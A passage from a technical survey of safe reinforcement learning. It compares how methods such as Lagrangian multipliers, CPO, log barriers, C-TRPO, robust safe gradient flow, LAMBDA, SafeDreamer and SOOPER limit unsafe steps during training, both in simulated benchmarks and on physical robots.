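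*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports absolute cost rates for three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, averaged over three runs of 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. On the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost rate of 0.17, or 1.7 million unsafe steps per run. The table shows the same conversion for the other rates. SAC-Lagrangian is the off-policy Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic.

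| Task | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 1.7 million | 500,000 | 3.3 million |
| Point robot, goals | 500,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1.7 million | 1.2 million | 7.2 million |

The published rates have only two decimals, so the true figure behind 100,000 could be anywhere from 50,000 to 150,000.

On the goal task, TRPO-Lagrangian took twice the 250,000 unsafe steps that the limit allows, and CPO took less than half the limit. But neither method learned the task. Their final returns were −1.6 and −0.4, compared with 25.7 for SAC-Lagrangian, so CPO's count may be low mostly because its robot seldom went anywhere useful.

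The hopper results show that a low final cost can follow many violations during training. TRPO-Lagrangian finished at 15.1 and CPO at 18.7, both under the limit, after 1.7 and 1.2 million unsafe steps. At 50 steps a second, those are about nine and seven hours of speeding in a 56-hour run. Many of these steps may have occurred in episodes that met the limit, because the hopper's episodes can end early. An episode that ends after 100 steps, 17 of them unsafe, has a cost of only 17.

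In these experiments, the off-policy method had the most unsafe steps of the three methods on every task. Its final policies also broke the limit on all three tasks, at costs of 57 to 265, so it was still adding violations when training stopped. Ray and colleagues had suggested that methods with a memory might do better, because an agent without stored data has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, but reusing data does not help much if the method fails to enforce the constraint.

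If a paper only plots cost per episode against the number of episodes, the total is the area under the curve. Suppose cost falls steadily from 60 to 25 over the first 1,000 episodes and then stays at 25 for another 9,000. The total is 1,000 × 42.5 + 9,000 × 25 = 267,500 unsafe steps. The limit of 25 per episode allows 250,000 of these, and the early breach adds only 17,500.

### The spread and the worst episodes

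The same total can come from many brief violations or a few long ones, so Eckel and colleagues measured the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, as a share of the episode's length. They took the worst episode in each batch and averaged over the worst tenth of batches. On the circle task, a step is unsafe when the robot is in the forbidden area. In the first third of training on this task, the figure was 83% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 57% for CPO. By the last third, it had fallen to 58% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 29% for CPO.

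Eckel and colleagues conclude that the on-policy methods explored most dangerously early in training. That holds for the circle and hopper tasks, but on the goal task the worst episode in each batch stayed nearly as dangerous throughout for CPO and became slightly more dangerous for TRPO-Lagrangian. Comparing worst episodes also favors off-policy methods, because their batches contained one episode each, while the on-policy batches contained 10 or 20.

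A case study in OmniSafe's documentation shows the distribution of all episode costs during training. It compares four algorithms on four tasks, with 10 million steps and five random seeds: PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, projection-based CPO and P3O, a variant of PPO that penalizes cost. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO achieved the highest rewards, but their costs fluctuated strongly, especially PPO-Lagrangian's. P3O achieved slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, and a smaller share of its episodes exceeded the limit. Projection-based CPO was likewise more conservative than CPO and achieved less reward.

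The case study also found that PPO-Lagrangian's largest violations were larger than those of a PID version or Sauté RL, which adds the remaining allowance to the state. It attributes PPO-Lagrangian's swings to the difficulty of choosing a starting value and learning rate for the multiplier.

Both comparisons leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may remove the episodes that would wreck a robot. Suppose 9,950 episodes have 20 unsafe steps each and another 50 are unsafe for all 1,000 steps. The mean is 24.9 and the standard deviation is about 69, so the filter removes every episode with more than about 232 unsafe steps. This removes all 50 of the worst episodes, along with 50,000 of the 249,000 unsafe steps, and leaves only episodes with 20 unsafe steps each. The plots are useful for comparing ordinary fluctuations, but they cannot show how bad the worst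 episode was.

### Setting the limit to zero

If 25 unsafe steps are too many, an engineer could set the limit to zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* for a zero limit whenever an unsafe step would be catastrophic, and they tested ten existing methods under that limit.

A limit of zero is a problem for a Lagrange multiplier λ because the measured cost can never be below the limit, so λ can only rise. With a step size of 0.01 and an average of five unsafe steps per episode, λ rises by 0.05 per update. After 1,000 updates it has risen by 50, which gives cost about 98% of the weight in the objective. The result then depends heavily on λ's initial value.

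CPO has a different problem. Its recovery steps ignore reward and continue until a single update can bring the predicted cost to zero. Wagner and colleagues found that most of its updates were at right angles to the direction that improves reward, or pointed away from it. They also constructed a small example in which CPO gets stuck. The agent must pass through a risky state to earn its reward and could learn to act safely there, but the quickest way to reduce cost is to avoid that state.

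The paper's own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. If the fraction is 0.75 and the best update could remove four unsafe steps per episode, the actual update has to remove at least three and can use the remaining freedom to improve reward. All methods trained for 20 million steps with five seeds on the harder versions of the tasks. The table shows their performance at the end of training.

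| Method | Car, circle: reward | Car, circle: cost | Point, goals: reward | Point, goals: cost | Point, goals: episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 22 | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 18 | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

On the circle task, SB-TRPO came close to zero cost and still earned most of PPO-Lagrangian's reward. On the goal task, no method came close to zero cost. PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 42 would have exceeded even the usual limit of 25. CPO had the lowest cost of the four, but its negative reward suggests that the robot moved away from its goals overall. SB-TRPO averaged 18 unsafe steps per episode, and 32% of its episodes contained at least one, so those episodes averaged about 56.

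The difficulty depends on the task. CPO had no measurable cost on a hopper with a speed limit, and its reward of 880 was slightly above SB-TRPO's 860. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning needs a tolerance of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 on the speed-limit and circle tasks. When they raised the limit to 15 for the existing methods, costs on the easier tasks rose to roughly 15, with little gain in reward. A limit of 25 can therefore permit many violations that aren't necessary for learning.

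Wagner and colleagues leave safety during training out of their scope and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. The final costs still give a rough idea of the total number of violations during training. On the goal task, 20 million steps make 20,000 episodes. If SB-TRPO's cost per episode never fell below its final value of 18, the run contained at least 360,000 unsafe steps, despite a cost limit of zero.

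### Why published results rarely give a count

Most benchmark tables describe the final policy. Ji and colleagues evaluated their final policies over ten iterations, and Spoor and colleagues scored only the final 5% of each run, which leaves out more than 33 million steps. Final scores from a few episodes can also be unreliable. In Eckel's experiments, CPO averaged about 10 unsafe steps per episode while training on the goal task, but its final policies averaged 42.6. Each score came from ten episodes, and the worse half averaged 85.2, exactly twice the overall average. The other half must have had no unsafe steps, so a few bad episodes determined the result.

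Learning curves cover all of training, but averaging them over seeds can hide violations. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps, and three runs each swing between 5 and 45 in a sine wave, a third of a cycle apart. Their average is always 25, although each run is above the limit half the time. Over 1,000 iterations, each run has a cumulative excess cost of about 6,400, while the averaged curve has none. Researchers would have to calculate the excess for each run before averaging. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a collection of benchmark results, includes raw data and detailed training logs, which may make this calculation possible for its methods.

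Even an exact count of unsafe steps doesn't give the number of accidents. Safety Gym's hazards are marked areas with no physical effect, so a robot can drive into one, stay there for 200 steps and drive out undamaged. A real hazard, such as a staircase, might end the experiment the first time the robot entered it. TRPO-Lagrangian's 500,000 unsafe steps on the goal task could be 25,000 crossings of 20 steps each or 2,500 stops of 200 steps each.

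Simulation is much better suited to comparing methods. Researchers can give two algorithms the same task and the same number of steps, repeat the runs with many seeds, and change one component at a time. A large difference that recurs across tasks and implementations is good evidence that one method causes fewer violations than another, at least on tasks of that kind. Engineers can't use that difference to predict how many motors will break. Ji and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer well to complex real-world applications and leave tests on physical robots to future work.

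## Methods designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit

A Lagrangian method that starts with λ = 0 does not penalize cost until the robot has exceeded the limit, and the limit does not affect CPO's updates until one would reach it. Several other methods use the remaining room below the limit, d − J_C(π), in every update, so the policy approaches the limit more slowly as it gets closer. These methods provably keep every later policy within the limit, or nearly so, if the first policy is within it and the measurements are accurate enough.

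### Barriers in the objective

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, introduced, adds a logarithmic barrier to PPO's clipped objective:

maximize PPO objective + (1/t)·log(d − J_C)

The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so in principle no gain in reward can offset reaching the limit. Proactive CPO uses almost the same curve but caps its slope. With t = 20, the walking robot would settle at 24.95 unsafe steps.

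Liu and colleagues show that, with m constraints, the barrier lowers the best achievable objective by at most m/t. Their proof assumes that any policy with zero gradient is optimal, which is often false for a neural network. A larger t reduces the drop in the objective, but Belouadah and colleagues note that it also makes the gradients near the limit steeper.

A single policy update can cross the limit even though the barrier is infinite there. For example, an update could take the robot from 24.95 unsafe steps to 25.1, where the logarithm is undefined. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) point out in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* that IPO therefore needs a safe initial policy. In one of IPO's tests, the Gather task from the CPO experiments, the initial policy was unsafe. The limit was 0.1 bombs per episode, and an untrained policy picked up about 0.8. IPO's published pseudocode has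 no step for an unsafe initial policy.

On average, IPO still earned more reward than CPO with a lower constraint cost on three simulated tasks with ten seeds each. When the experimenters relaxed the bomb limit to 1, CPO's policy picked up about one bomb per episode and IPO's picked up about 0.25, for almost the same reward.

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the size of the jump as well. Their method, LB-SGD, lets each update use at most half of the remaining room. If the room is r, the cost rises at slope s in the chosen direction, and M is an upper bound on its curvature, then the policy parameters may move a distance of at most:

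r / (2s + √(rM))

With r = 4, s = 1 and M = 1, the distance is 1 and the cost rises by at most 1.5. With r = 0.04, the distance is 0.018. The policy can approach the limit but never reach it. The algorithm estimates r from noisy episodes, so it uses a value from the low end of the confidence interval for r. The proof shows that all policies are safe with high probability.

The proof requires a starting policy strictly inside the limit and known bounds on the curvature. The method also needs a lot of data near the limit. When the gap between the policy's cost and the limit halves, the cost estimate must be about four times as accurate to keep the barrier's gradient equally reliable, which takes 16 times as many episodes. For general problems, the total amount of data grows like 1/ε⁷ as the tolerance ε shrinks, so halving the tolerance takes 128 times as much data.

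Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD on the three Safety Gym robots with five seeds each. They first trained a policy on an easier task with a larger goal area, then made the goal area smaller. LB-SGD stayed within the limit after the change, while an augmented Lagrangian method had to relearn its multiplier and its cost rose quickly. LB-SGD finished with somewhat less reward. The experiment supports the method only once a safe policy exists. The agent also estimated cost with a learned model of its environment, which violated the proof's assumption that measurements are unbiased.

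### A trust region made of safe policies

A barrier in the objective keeps the final policy slightly away from the best permitted one. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, leave the objective alone and build the barrier into the trust region. Their method, C-TRPO, measures the size of an update as KL + βD, where D depends on the room r and the predicted rise in cost A:

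D = A − (r − A)·log(r / (r − A)) if A is below r, and infinity otherwise

Any policy predicted to reach the limit is infinitely far from the current policy, so the trust region contains only policies with a predicted cost below the limit. For a small predicted change in cost A, D is about A²/(2r), where r is the room left below the limit. With δ = 0.01 and β = 1, one update can raise the predicted cost by about 0.45 when r is 10, and by about 0.14 when r is 1. As β approaches zero, the update becomes the same as CPO's.

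C-TRPO also has a slightly better worst-case bound than CPO. The sum of the KL divergence and βD cannot exceed δ, so a larger βD leaves less room for KL divergence. If βD takes three quarters of δ, the worst-case prediction error halves. But both bounds contain the same maximum over all states, which cannot be measured.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that training never leaves the safe set if steps are infinitely small, costs are exact and the policy class can represent every policy. The working algorithm can leave the safe set because it predicts A from the old policy's episodes. When this happens, it ignores reward and reduces cost, as CPO does, but continues until cost falls to 80% of the limit, which is 20 unsafe steps for a limit of 25.

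The experiments compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 10 million steps per run. The table gives the cumulative excess cost of six methods, rounded to the nearest ten. "PID" is PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, and P3O penalizes excess cost with a fixed weight.

| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | IPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
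| Ant, speed limit | 240 | 1,320 | 1,770 | 1,420 | 1,550 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 110 | 1,140 | 3,340 | 2,090 | 2,350 | 230 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 190 | 120 | 1,300 | 910 | 580 | 0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,060 | 3,570 | 5,910 | 3,650 | 3,960 | 10 |
| Race car, circle | 1,470 | 2,250 | 6,320 | 2,570 | 5,930 | 1,370 |
| Point robot, goals | 2,460 | 2,530 | 5,140 | 2,230 | 3,500 | 1,210 |
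| Point robot, pushing | 2,630 | 2,700 | 3,460 | 1,980 | 2,460 | 830 |
| Car, buttons | 6,300 | 6,070 | 22,550 | 3,260 | 6,570 | 12,130 |

C-TRPO had less excess cost than PPO-Lagrangian on every task and less than CPO on six of the eight. The large improvements over CPO were on three of the speed-limit tasks, where C-TRPO's excess was 70% to 91% lower. On the point robot's two tasks, the two methods differed by about 3%, well within the variation between seeds. IPO had more excess cost than CPO on seven tasks, despite its infinite barrier.

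P3O, which uses a fixed penalty, had the lowest excess on six tasks. On the speed-limit tasks, it also earned at least 97% of C-TRPO's reward. On the race car task, it earned a reward of only 0.9, compared with 30.3 for C-TRPO.

Part of C-TRPO's advantage comes from its rule of recovering to 80% of the limit. When Milosevic and colleagues added the same rule to CPO, CPO's excess cost fell, but C-TRPO without the rule still had less. The new trust region therefore also contributes.

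### Robust safe gradient flow

A third design starts from g, the direction that raises reward fastest, and finds the nearest direction that also satisfies a condition on cost. As in CPO's update, b is the gradient of cost and c is the current excess, which is negative for a safe policy. With θ for the policy's parameters and h for the step size, the update is:

choose x to minimize ‖x − g‖² subject to αc + bᵀx + (β/2)‖x‖² ≤ 0

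θ ← θ + hx

The first two terms of the condition limit how fast the cost may rise. If αh is 0.1, an update can use up at most a tenth of the room left below the limit, so a room of 10 shrinks to no less than 9 after one update and 8.1 after two. A robot that is 10 over the limit has to remove at least a tenth of the excess.

The third term guards against curvature, which CPO's linear approximation of cost leaves out. Let L be the fastest rate at which the cost gradient can change. Over a step of hx, curvature adds at most (Lh²/2)‖x‖² to the cost, and the condition has already set aside (βh/2)‖x‖². That is enough if h is below β/L, so:

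c_new ≤ (1 − αh)·c

A safe policy has a negative c, so the next policy is also safe if αh is below 1. If a policy is so far over the limit that no direction meets the condition, the algorithm ignores the reward and follows −b/β.

With β = 1, the chosen direction is (g − ub)/(1 + u) for some u ≥ 0. Mestres and colleagues note that this is a Lagrangian step with u in place of the multiplier. The algorithm computes u from scratch at each update, so it keeps no running sum that could overshoot.

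Their 2025 version handled expected costs and required unbiased estimates. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) introduced the robust version. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues extended the theory to constraints such as a cap on the probability of failure, and to the biased estimates that PPO and learned critics produce.

### The bound and the data it requires

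The 2026 theorem bounds the excess of every policy in a run of K updates. With a constant step size, the excess after k updates is at most:

c_k ≤ (1 − αh)ᵏ·c₀ + (1 − (1 − αh)ᵏ)·v

v = e_c + ε + (√n·e_g + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh))

Here n is the number of policy parameters, e_c is the bias of the cost estimate, e_g is the bias of each component of its gradient, and ε is the tolerance for sampling error. If the sampling error exceeds ε with probability at most p at each update, the bound holds throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Kp. The theorem also assumes that at every update there is a direction that meets the cost condition.

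If the first policy is safe, no later policy exceeds the limit by more than v. Lowering the limit by v in advance would prevent that violation. If the first policy is unsafe, each update multiplies its excess by 1 − αh until only v remains. With αh = 0.1, a robot that starts 20 over the limit is at most about 7 + v over after ten updates. The excess can add up to 200 over the whole recovery, not counting v.

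Most of the data goes into estimating the cost gradient. If each gradient sample has components no larger than B, the number of rollouts (runs of the current policy) per update must be at least:

N ≥ 2nB²·ln(4n/p) / ε²

For 100,000 parameters, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.00001, this requires roughly 490 million rollouts per update. At ten seconds per rollout, a single robot would need about 155 years for each update. Estimating the cost alone to the same tolerance would take only about 2,600 rollouts if each measured cost lay between −1 and 1. Extra rollouts also do not reduce bias. With 100,000 parameters, a bias of 0.001 in each component gives an overall bias of about 0.32, roughly three times the tolerance.

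Mestres and colleagues trained the humanoid to squat and crawl using 4,096 rollouts of 24 steps per update, about 120,000 times fewer than in this example. They state that their experiments do not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, including those on the number of rollouts and the step size. They also have no tight estimate of the biases.

At the humanoid's settings (α = 0.00002, β = 1 and h = 0.5), the bound would be uninformative even if the sample requirement were met. With no bias and ε = 0.1, v would be at least 250, while the highest possible discounted cost is about 100. If the starting policy were unsafe, the bound would also still include 94% of the initial excess after the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run, because αh is only 0.00001. At the drone's settings (α = 0.1 and h = 0.15), v is at least 0.15 and the initial excess in the bound halves every 46 updates, so the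 bound could be informative if the estimates were good enough.

### Safe starts and cost estimates

These guarantees require a safe starting policy but do not provide one. For LB-SGD, the starting policy came from ordinary training on an easier task. C-TRPO and the gradient flow can start from a policy outside the limit, but the robot then has to run unsafe policies until training brings them within it.

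These methods also require an estimate of how far the current policy's cost is below the limit, and the estimate's accuracy matters most when that margin is small. If a batch of ten episodes measures the walking robot's cost with a typical error of 5 unsafe steps, reducing the error to 0.5 would take 1,000 episodes, or about five and a half hours of walking for each update.

When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to C-TRPO's cost estimates on the ant task, cumulative excess cost rose with the noise level. In LB-SGD, noise can make the estimated room below the limit zero or negative, which would break the barrier formula. Usmanova and colleagues replace such values with a small positive number. This keeps the calculation stable, but training continues as if the policy were safe.

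### The humanoid and drone experiments

Mestres and colleagues trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and the Crazyflie, a drone about 10 centimeters across. At each iteration, their program first computes an ordinary PPO update. If the resulting policy change doesn't meet the cost condition, the program replaces it with the nearest change that does, and halves the replacement up to four times if it would move the policy too far.

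This version estimates cost only up to the end of each rollout, which for the squatting humanoid lasts 24 steps, or less than half a second. A robot that was unsafe at every step would therefore have an estimated cost of about 12 instead of nearly 100. The estimate can still show correctly whether the policy is over the limit, because the limit is zero and safe steps count as slightly negative. But it misses a fall that happens a second after the mistake that caused it, unless the fall appears in a later rollout.

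In the squatting task, the humanoid had to imitate a recorded human motion while keeping its base at least 0.4 meters above the ground. The comparison used five seeds and measured safety by the share of episodes with at least one violation. The gradient-flow method was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, with very similar reward. Plain PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe states did about as well as the gradient flow on both safety and reward, if the penalty weight was well chosen.

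This result fits P3O's low excess cost on the speed-limit tasks. According to Mestres and colleagues, the gradient flow has the advantage of not needing a penalty weight, since the right weight depends heavily on the task and is not known in advance. However, the gradient flow has its own settings. The drone's α was 5,000 times the humanoid's, so an engineer with a new robot would still have to choose a value.

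In two other humanoid tasks, the only baseline was plain PPO trained on the same reward. For crawling, the robot had to keep its base and head below 0.2 meters, a limit tightened gradually from 0.3. For walking, the constraint covered the robot's height, tilt and balance. The gradient flow violated the constraints much less often than PPO in both tasks. This shows that the constraint had an effect, but not that the gradient flow enforces it better than a multiplier would.

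The drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds while staying at least 0.1 meters from obstacles, some of which flew toward it. The baseline was PPO with penalties for entering that margin or being on course to enter it within half a second. The gradient flow kept the violation rate low throughout training and earned a task reward similar to PPO's. PPO gave up safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable. Mestres and colleagues say that more careful tuning might have made PPO safer, and they did not test CPO or PPO-Lagrangian on this task.

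All training took place in simulation, with thousands of robots running in parallel, so every violation during training happened to a simulated robot. The squatting run took about 590 million steps, which would take a single G1 about 137 days at 50 steps a second. The real robots ran only finished policies. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, and the G1 carried out the motions it had learned. These demonstrations are evidence that the policies can work on hardware, but their violation rate was not measured.

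## Trials on physical robots with off-policy and model-based methods

The simulated squatting run would have kept a real humanoid moving for 137 days, so training on the robot itself requires methods that need much less data. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a small four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 steps, or about two hours. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of robot with a Lagrange multiplier, using about 60,000 to 200,000 steps depending on the surface. A typical on-policy benchmark run of 10 million steps is 50 to 170 times as long as those runs.

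At a cost rate of 2.5%, a run of 60,000 steps contains 1,500 unsafe steps, compared with 250,000 in the benchmark run.

### Getting more out of each step

Both walking trials used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. Ha and colleagues made two training updates per time step. If each update drew 256 stored time steps at random, training would use each one about 500 times on average.

Reusing data lets a robot learn in fewer steps, but it does not reduce the share of steps that are unsafe. SAC-Lagrangian had the most unsafe steps in Eckel and colleagues' benchmark runs, where every method trained for equally long. Reusing data leads to fewer unsafe steps in total only if the robot learns its task early and training then stops. Old data can also make the cost critic's estimates lag behind the current policy.

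Model-based methods train a neural network to predict the next state, the reward and the cost. The policy can then practice in imagined episodes, where a fall does no damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which generates about 12 million imagined steps for every 1,000-step episode in the environment. The model still needs data to learn which movements lead to a fall.

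### A Minitaur that learned to walk with a multiplier

The robot in both walking trials was a Minitaur, which weighs about 7 kg, is 60 cm long and has eight motors. Ha and colleagues wanted to keep its torso within 15 degrees of pitch (forward or backward tilt) and 30 degrees of roll (sideways tilt). At each step, the program computed a safety margin:

margin = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

The constraint required the expected margin to be at least zero. The multiplier λ rose when the average margin was negative and fell when it was positive. A second critic predicted future margins.

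A policy can meet this constraint and still fall often. An upright robot has a margin of 15 degrees, and one lying on its side has a margin of −60. If the robot is upright in four attempts out of five and on its side in the fifth, the average margin is zero.

The robot learned separate policies for walking forward and backward. Before each attempt, a scheduler picked the direction that led back toward the center of the training area, so nobody had to carry the robot there. The table shows how much training each surface took and how often a person had to step in.

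| Surface | Steps | Time | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | about 60,000 per policy | 1.5 hours | 0, 0 and 2 in three runs |
| Rubber doormats with crevices | 150,000 | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
| Memory-foam mattress | 200,000 | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |

The earlier trial needed hundreds of manual interventions in a single run. Ha and colleagues attribute the extra resets on the two harder surfaces largely to the smaller training areas.

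The robot could fall without needing a manual reset, because a hand-designed controller stood it up again. This took more than 12 seconds, longer than an attempt at walking. Ha and colleagues do not report how many times the robot fell on hardware, but the timing gives a rough upper limit. At about 50 steps a second, the 120,000 steps on flat ground took 40 minutes. If the robot spent all of the other 50 minutes getting up, it did so at most about 250 times.

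A similar calculation gives a rough lower limit on the number of attempts that ended early in the 2018 trial, which had no cost constraint but did penalize sideways tilt in the reward. The robot made about 400 attempts of up to 500 steps each, which would have totaled 200,000 steps if none had ended early. It took only 160,000, so at least 80 attempts must have ended early, most of them probably because the robot fell. The published totals for attempts and steps are both rounded, so the true minimum could be well below 80.

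The multiplier was only one of several protections. Ha and colleagues filtered frequencies above 5 Hz out of the motor commands, because random exploration is jerky and wears out the motors. They also set the motors to respond softly and hung the cables from an overhead rod so the robot would not get tangled. All the hardware runs combined these measures with the tilt constraint, so they do not show how much the multiplier contributed. The robot's low weight probably helped too. Haarnoja and colleagues called the lack of a safety layer a critical obstacle to training bigger robots this way.

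### Forty falls in simulation

To isolate the effect of the constraint, Ha and colleagues trained a simulated Minitaur with five random seeds per setting. With the learned λ, the robot fell about 40 times before it had a successful policy, compared with more than 100 times without any safety term. These are the only fall counts in the paper, and the hardware runs used none of the simulated data.

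A fixed penalty on tilt with a weight of 1 caused even fewer falls than the learned λ, while a weight of 100 was too high and reduced reward. Ha and colleagues argue that a learned λ is still preferable on a robot because searching for the right weight there is infeasible. Their results support this, since a search that included one run with a weight of zero would cause more than 100 falls, over twice as many as the whole run with the learned λ. But an engineer with a simulator could do the search there, as Ha and colleagues in effect did in this experiment. It is unknown whether a weight of 1 would also have been best on the real Minitaur.

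The experiment is six years old and used a light, stable robot. It is good evidence that a multiplier can reduce falls without searching for the penalty weight, but 40 falls would be far too many for a heavy robot that a single fall could break.

### Practicing inside a learned model

LAMBDA combines an augmented Lagrangian with a model of the environment. To allow for errors in the model, it samples several models that fit the data about equally well and runs the policy in each. It then uses the highest reward estimate, which encourages the agent to try new behavior, and the highest cost estimate, which discourages behavior that might be unsafe. A variant of LAMBDA that instead averaged over five sampled models found policies that were less safe and earned less reward.

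On six Safety Gym tasks with camera images as input, LAMBDA was the only method whose final policies met the cost limit every time, though it failed to learn one task, which required a robot to push a box. LAMBDA trained for one or two million steps, compared with 10 million for the on-policy baselines, or 100 million for the four-legged Doggo. Its cost rate during training was similar to the baselines', so it took fewer unsafe steps in total mainly because it trained for a fifth to a fiftieth as many steps.

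As and colleagues estimate that gathering this data on real robots would take about 30 minutes for the Point robot, 60 for the Car and 167 for Doggo. These estimates are probably too low, because they were calculated by multiplying one million steps by the simulator's internal time step. Doggo trained for two million steps, and the simulator takes a random number of internal steps before each new camera image. Computation would also slow the process, since one million steps took about 18 hours of training on the graphics card used in the experiments. A real robot would therefore spend most of the run waiting.

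*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) can also use its model to plan while the robot acts. Before each action, it simulates many short sequences of actions and scales up the predicted cost of each to the length of a full episode. With a 15-step plan, a 1,000-step episode and a cost limit of 25, one predicted unsafe step scales up to about 67, so it rejects the plan. If enough plans pass, it favors those with the highest reward, or the highest reward minus λ times cost. If too few pass, it favors the plans with the lowest cost. It then executes the first action and plans again.

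Huang and colleagues blame the cost critic for the poor results of earlier Lagrangian methods at low cost limits. Scaling up the cost of a short plan avoids relying on that critic, but the scaled estimate misses a fall that would happen just after the plan ends. SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all of them simulated.

Neither method guarantees safe training. In the LAMBDA paper, As and colleagues described satisfying the constraint during learning, and not only at the end, as an open question. Their later method, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), addresses it by requiring each policy to meet the cost limit under the worst model still consistent with the data. The agent starts from policies already known to be safe and explores where the model is most uncertain. As the model improves, more policies meet this requirement.

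On two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred zero constraint cost over ten episodes of exploration, while a version that used only the average model violated the constraint. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward. The model in these tests was a Gaussian process, which gives a margin of error with every prediction. This is close to the setting of the paper's proof, which shows that, with high probability, every policy meets the limit on expected cost.

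For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks. Randomly initialized networks cannot predict danger, so the experiments begin with 200,000 steps in which violations are not penalized. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the limit much less than LAMBDA, CPO and a version of SafeDreamer. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, which seems small in a simulator, but on hardware it would be as long as the Minitaur's entire training on the mattress. The robot would need supervision or some other protection throughout.

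### How a wrong model causes a real fall

Policy training tends to exploit the model's errors, just as it favors actions whose cost a critic underestimates. An error in the model can affect a whole sequence of movements.

Small errors also add up when the model predicts many steps ahead. Suppose a new gait tips the walking robot to 31 degrees after 15 steps, past a safety limit of 30. If the model underestimates the change in tilt by 0.3 degrees per step, it predicts a tilt of 26.5 degrees, which is below the limit. Training on these predictions therefore doesn't correct the gait, and the real robot exceeds the limit every time it repeats it.

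LAMBDA updates λ from imagined costs, so it has the same weakness as methods that update λ from a critic's estimates. SafeDreamer updates λ from the costs of real episodes, but a higher λ does not correct the model. If the model still predicts zero cost for the dangerous gait, the penalty for that gait stays at zero however large λ becomes.

Comparing several models helps when their predictions differ. Suppose five models predict costs of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 26 for a new policy, and the limit is 15. The average is 13, so a program that uses the average would try the policy. A pessimistic program would reject it because of the fifth prediction, correctly if the fifth model is the accurate one. But all five models learn from the same data, so if the robot has never stepped on a wet floor, they may all wrongly predict that the floor is safe.

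### A race car that learned on the track

Two methods from 2026 used this kind of pessimism while training on a physical robot. In both trials, a fast remote-controlled race car received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind obstacles made of tires. Delays in the motors and the motion-tracking cameras made the car hard to predict.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the car a cautious policy to fall back on, which they call the prior policy. Their method, SOOPER, lets the new policy act at step t as long as:

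cost so far + γᵗ × (pessimistic estimate of future cost) < d

The estimate assumes that the car takes the new policy's next action and then follows the prior policy. It adds a penalty for uncertainty wherever the models disagree. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 25, the car has used up 10, and the prior policy would add 8. If the penalty is 5, the total is 23 and the new policy may act. If the penalty is 9, the total is 27 and the prior policy takes over.

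SOOPER doesn't need a multiplier to balance reward and cost during training. Episodes simulated by the model end whenever the prior policy would take over, and the new policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover when it can do better itself. It has been proven that, with high probability, the policy used in every episode keeps its expected cost within the limit, assuming that the prior policy is safe and the model's margins of error are reliable.

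The first hardware trial used a prior policy from a simulator. Over five runs, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and by the end the car earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy. In a second trial, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, about ten minutes of data. The average cost over five runs again stayed within the limit. They used a multiplier to train this prior, but only on the recorded data, so any unsafe policies produced during that training never drove the car.

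These are among the most encouraging results on hardware, but the car could stay within the cost limit and still hit things. The cost is the kinetic energy lost in collisions plus a penalty for leaving the track area, so a light bump adds little. The published curves are also averages over runs, so a high-cost episode in one run may not be visible.

The trials on the car did not include a Lagrangian method. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER and a standard primal-dual method from the same prior policies on five tasks with different physics from the ones used to train the priors. SOOPER's largest recorded cost stayed within the limit on all five. When the other methods met the limit, they earned no more reward than SOOPER.

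SOOPER also stayed within the limits when the experimenters added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, even though the prior policies had trained without them. This suggests that a sufficiently cautious prior can tolerate some mismatch with reality.

### A multiplier at work on the real car

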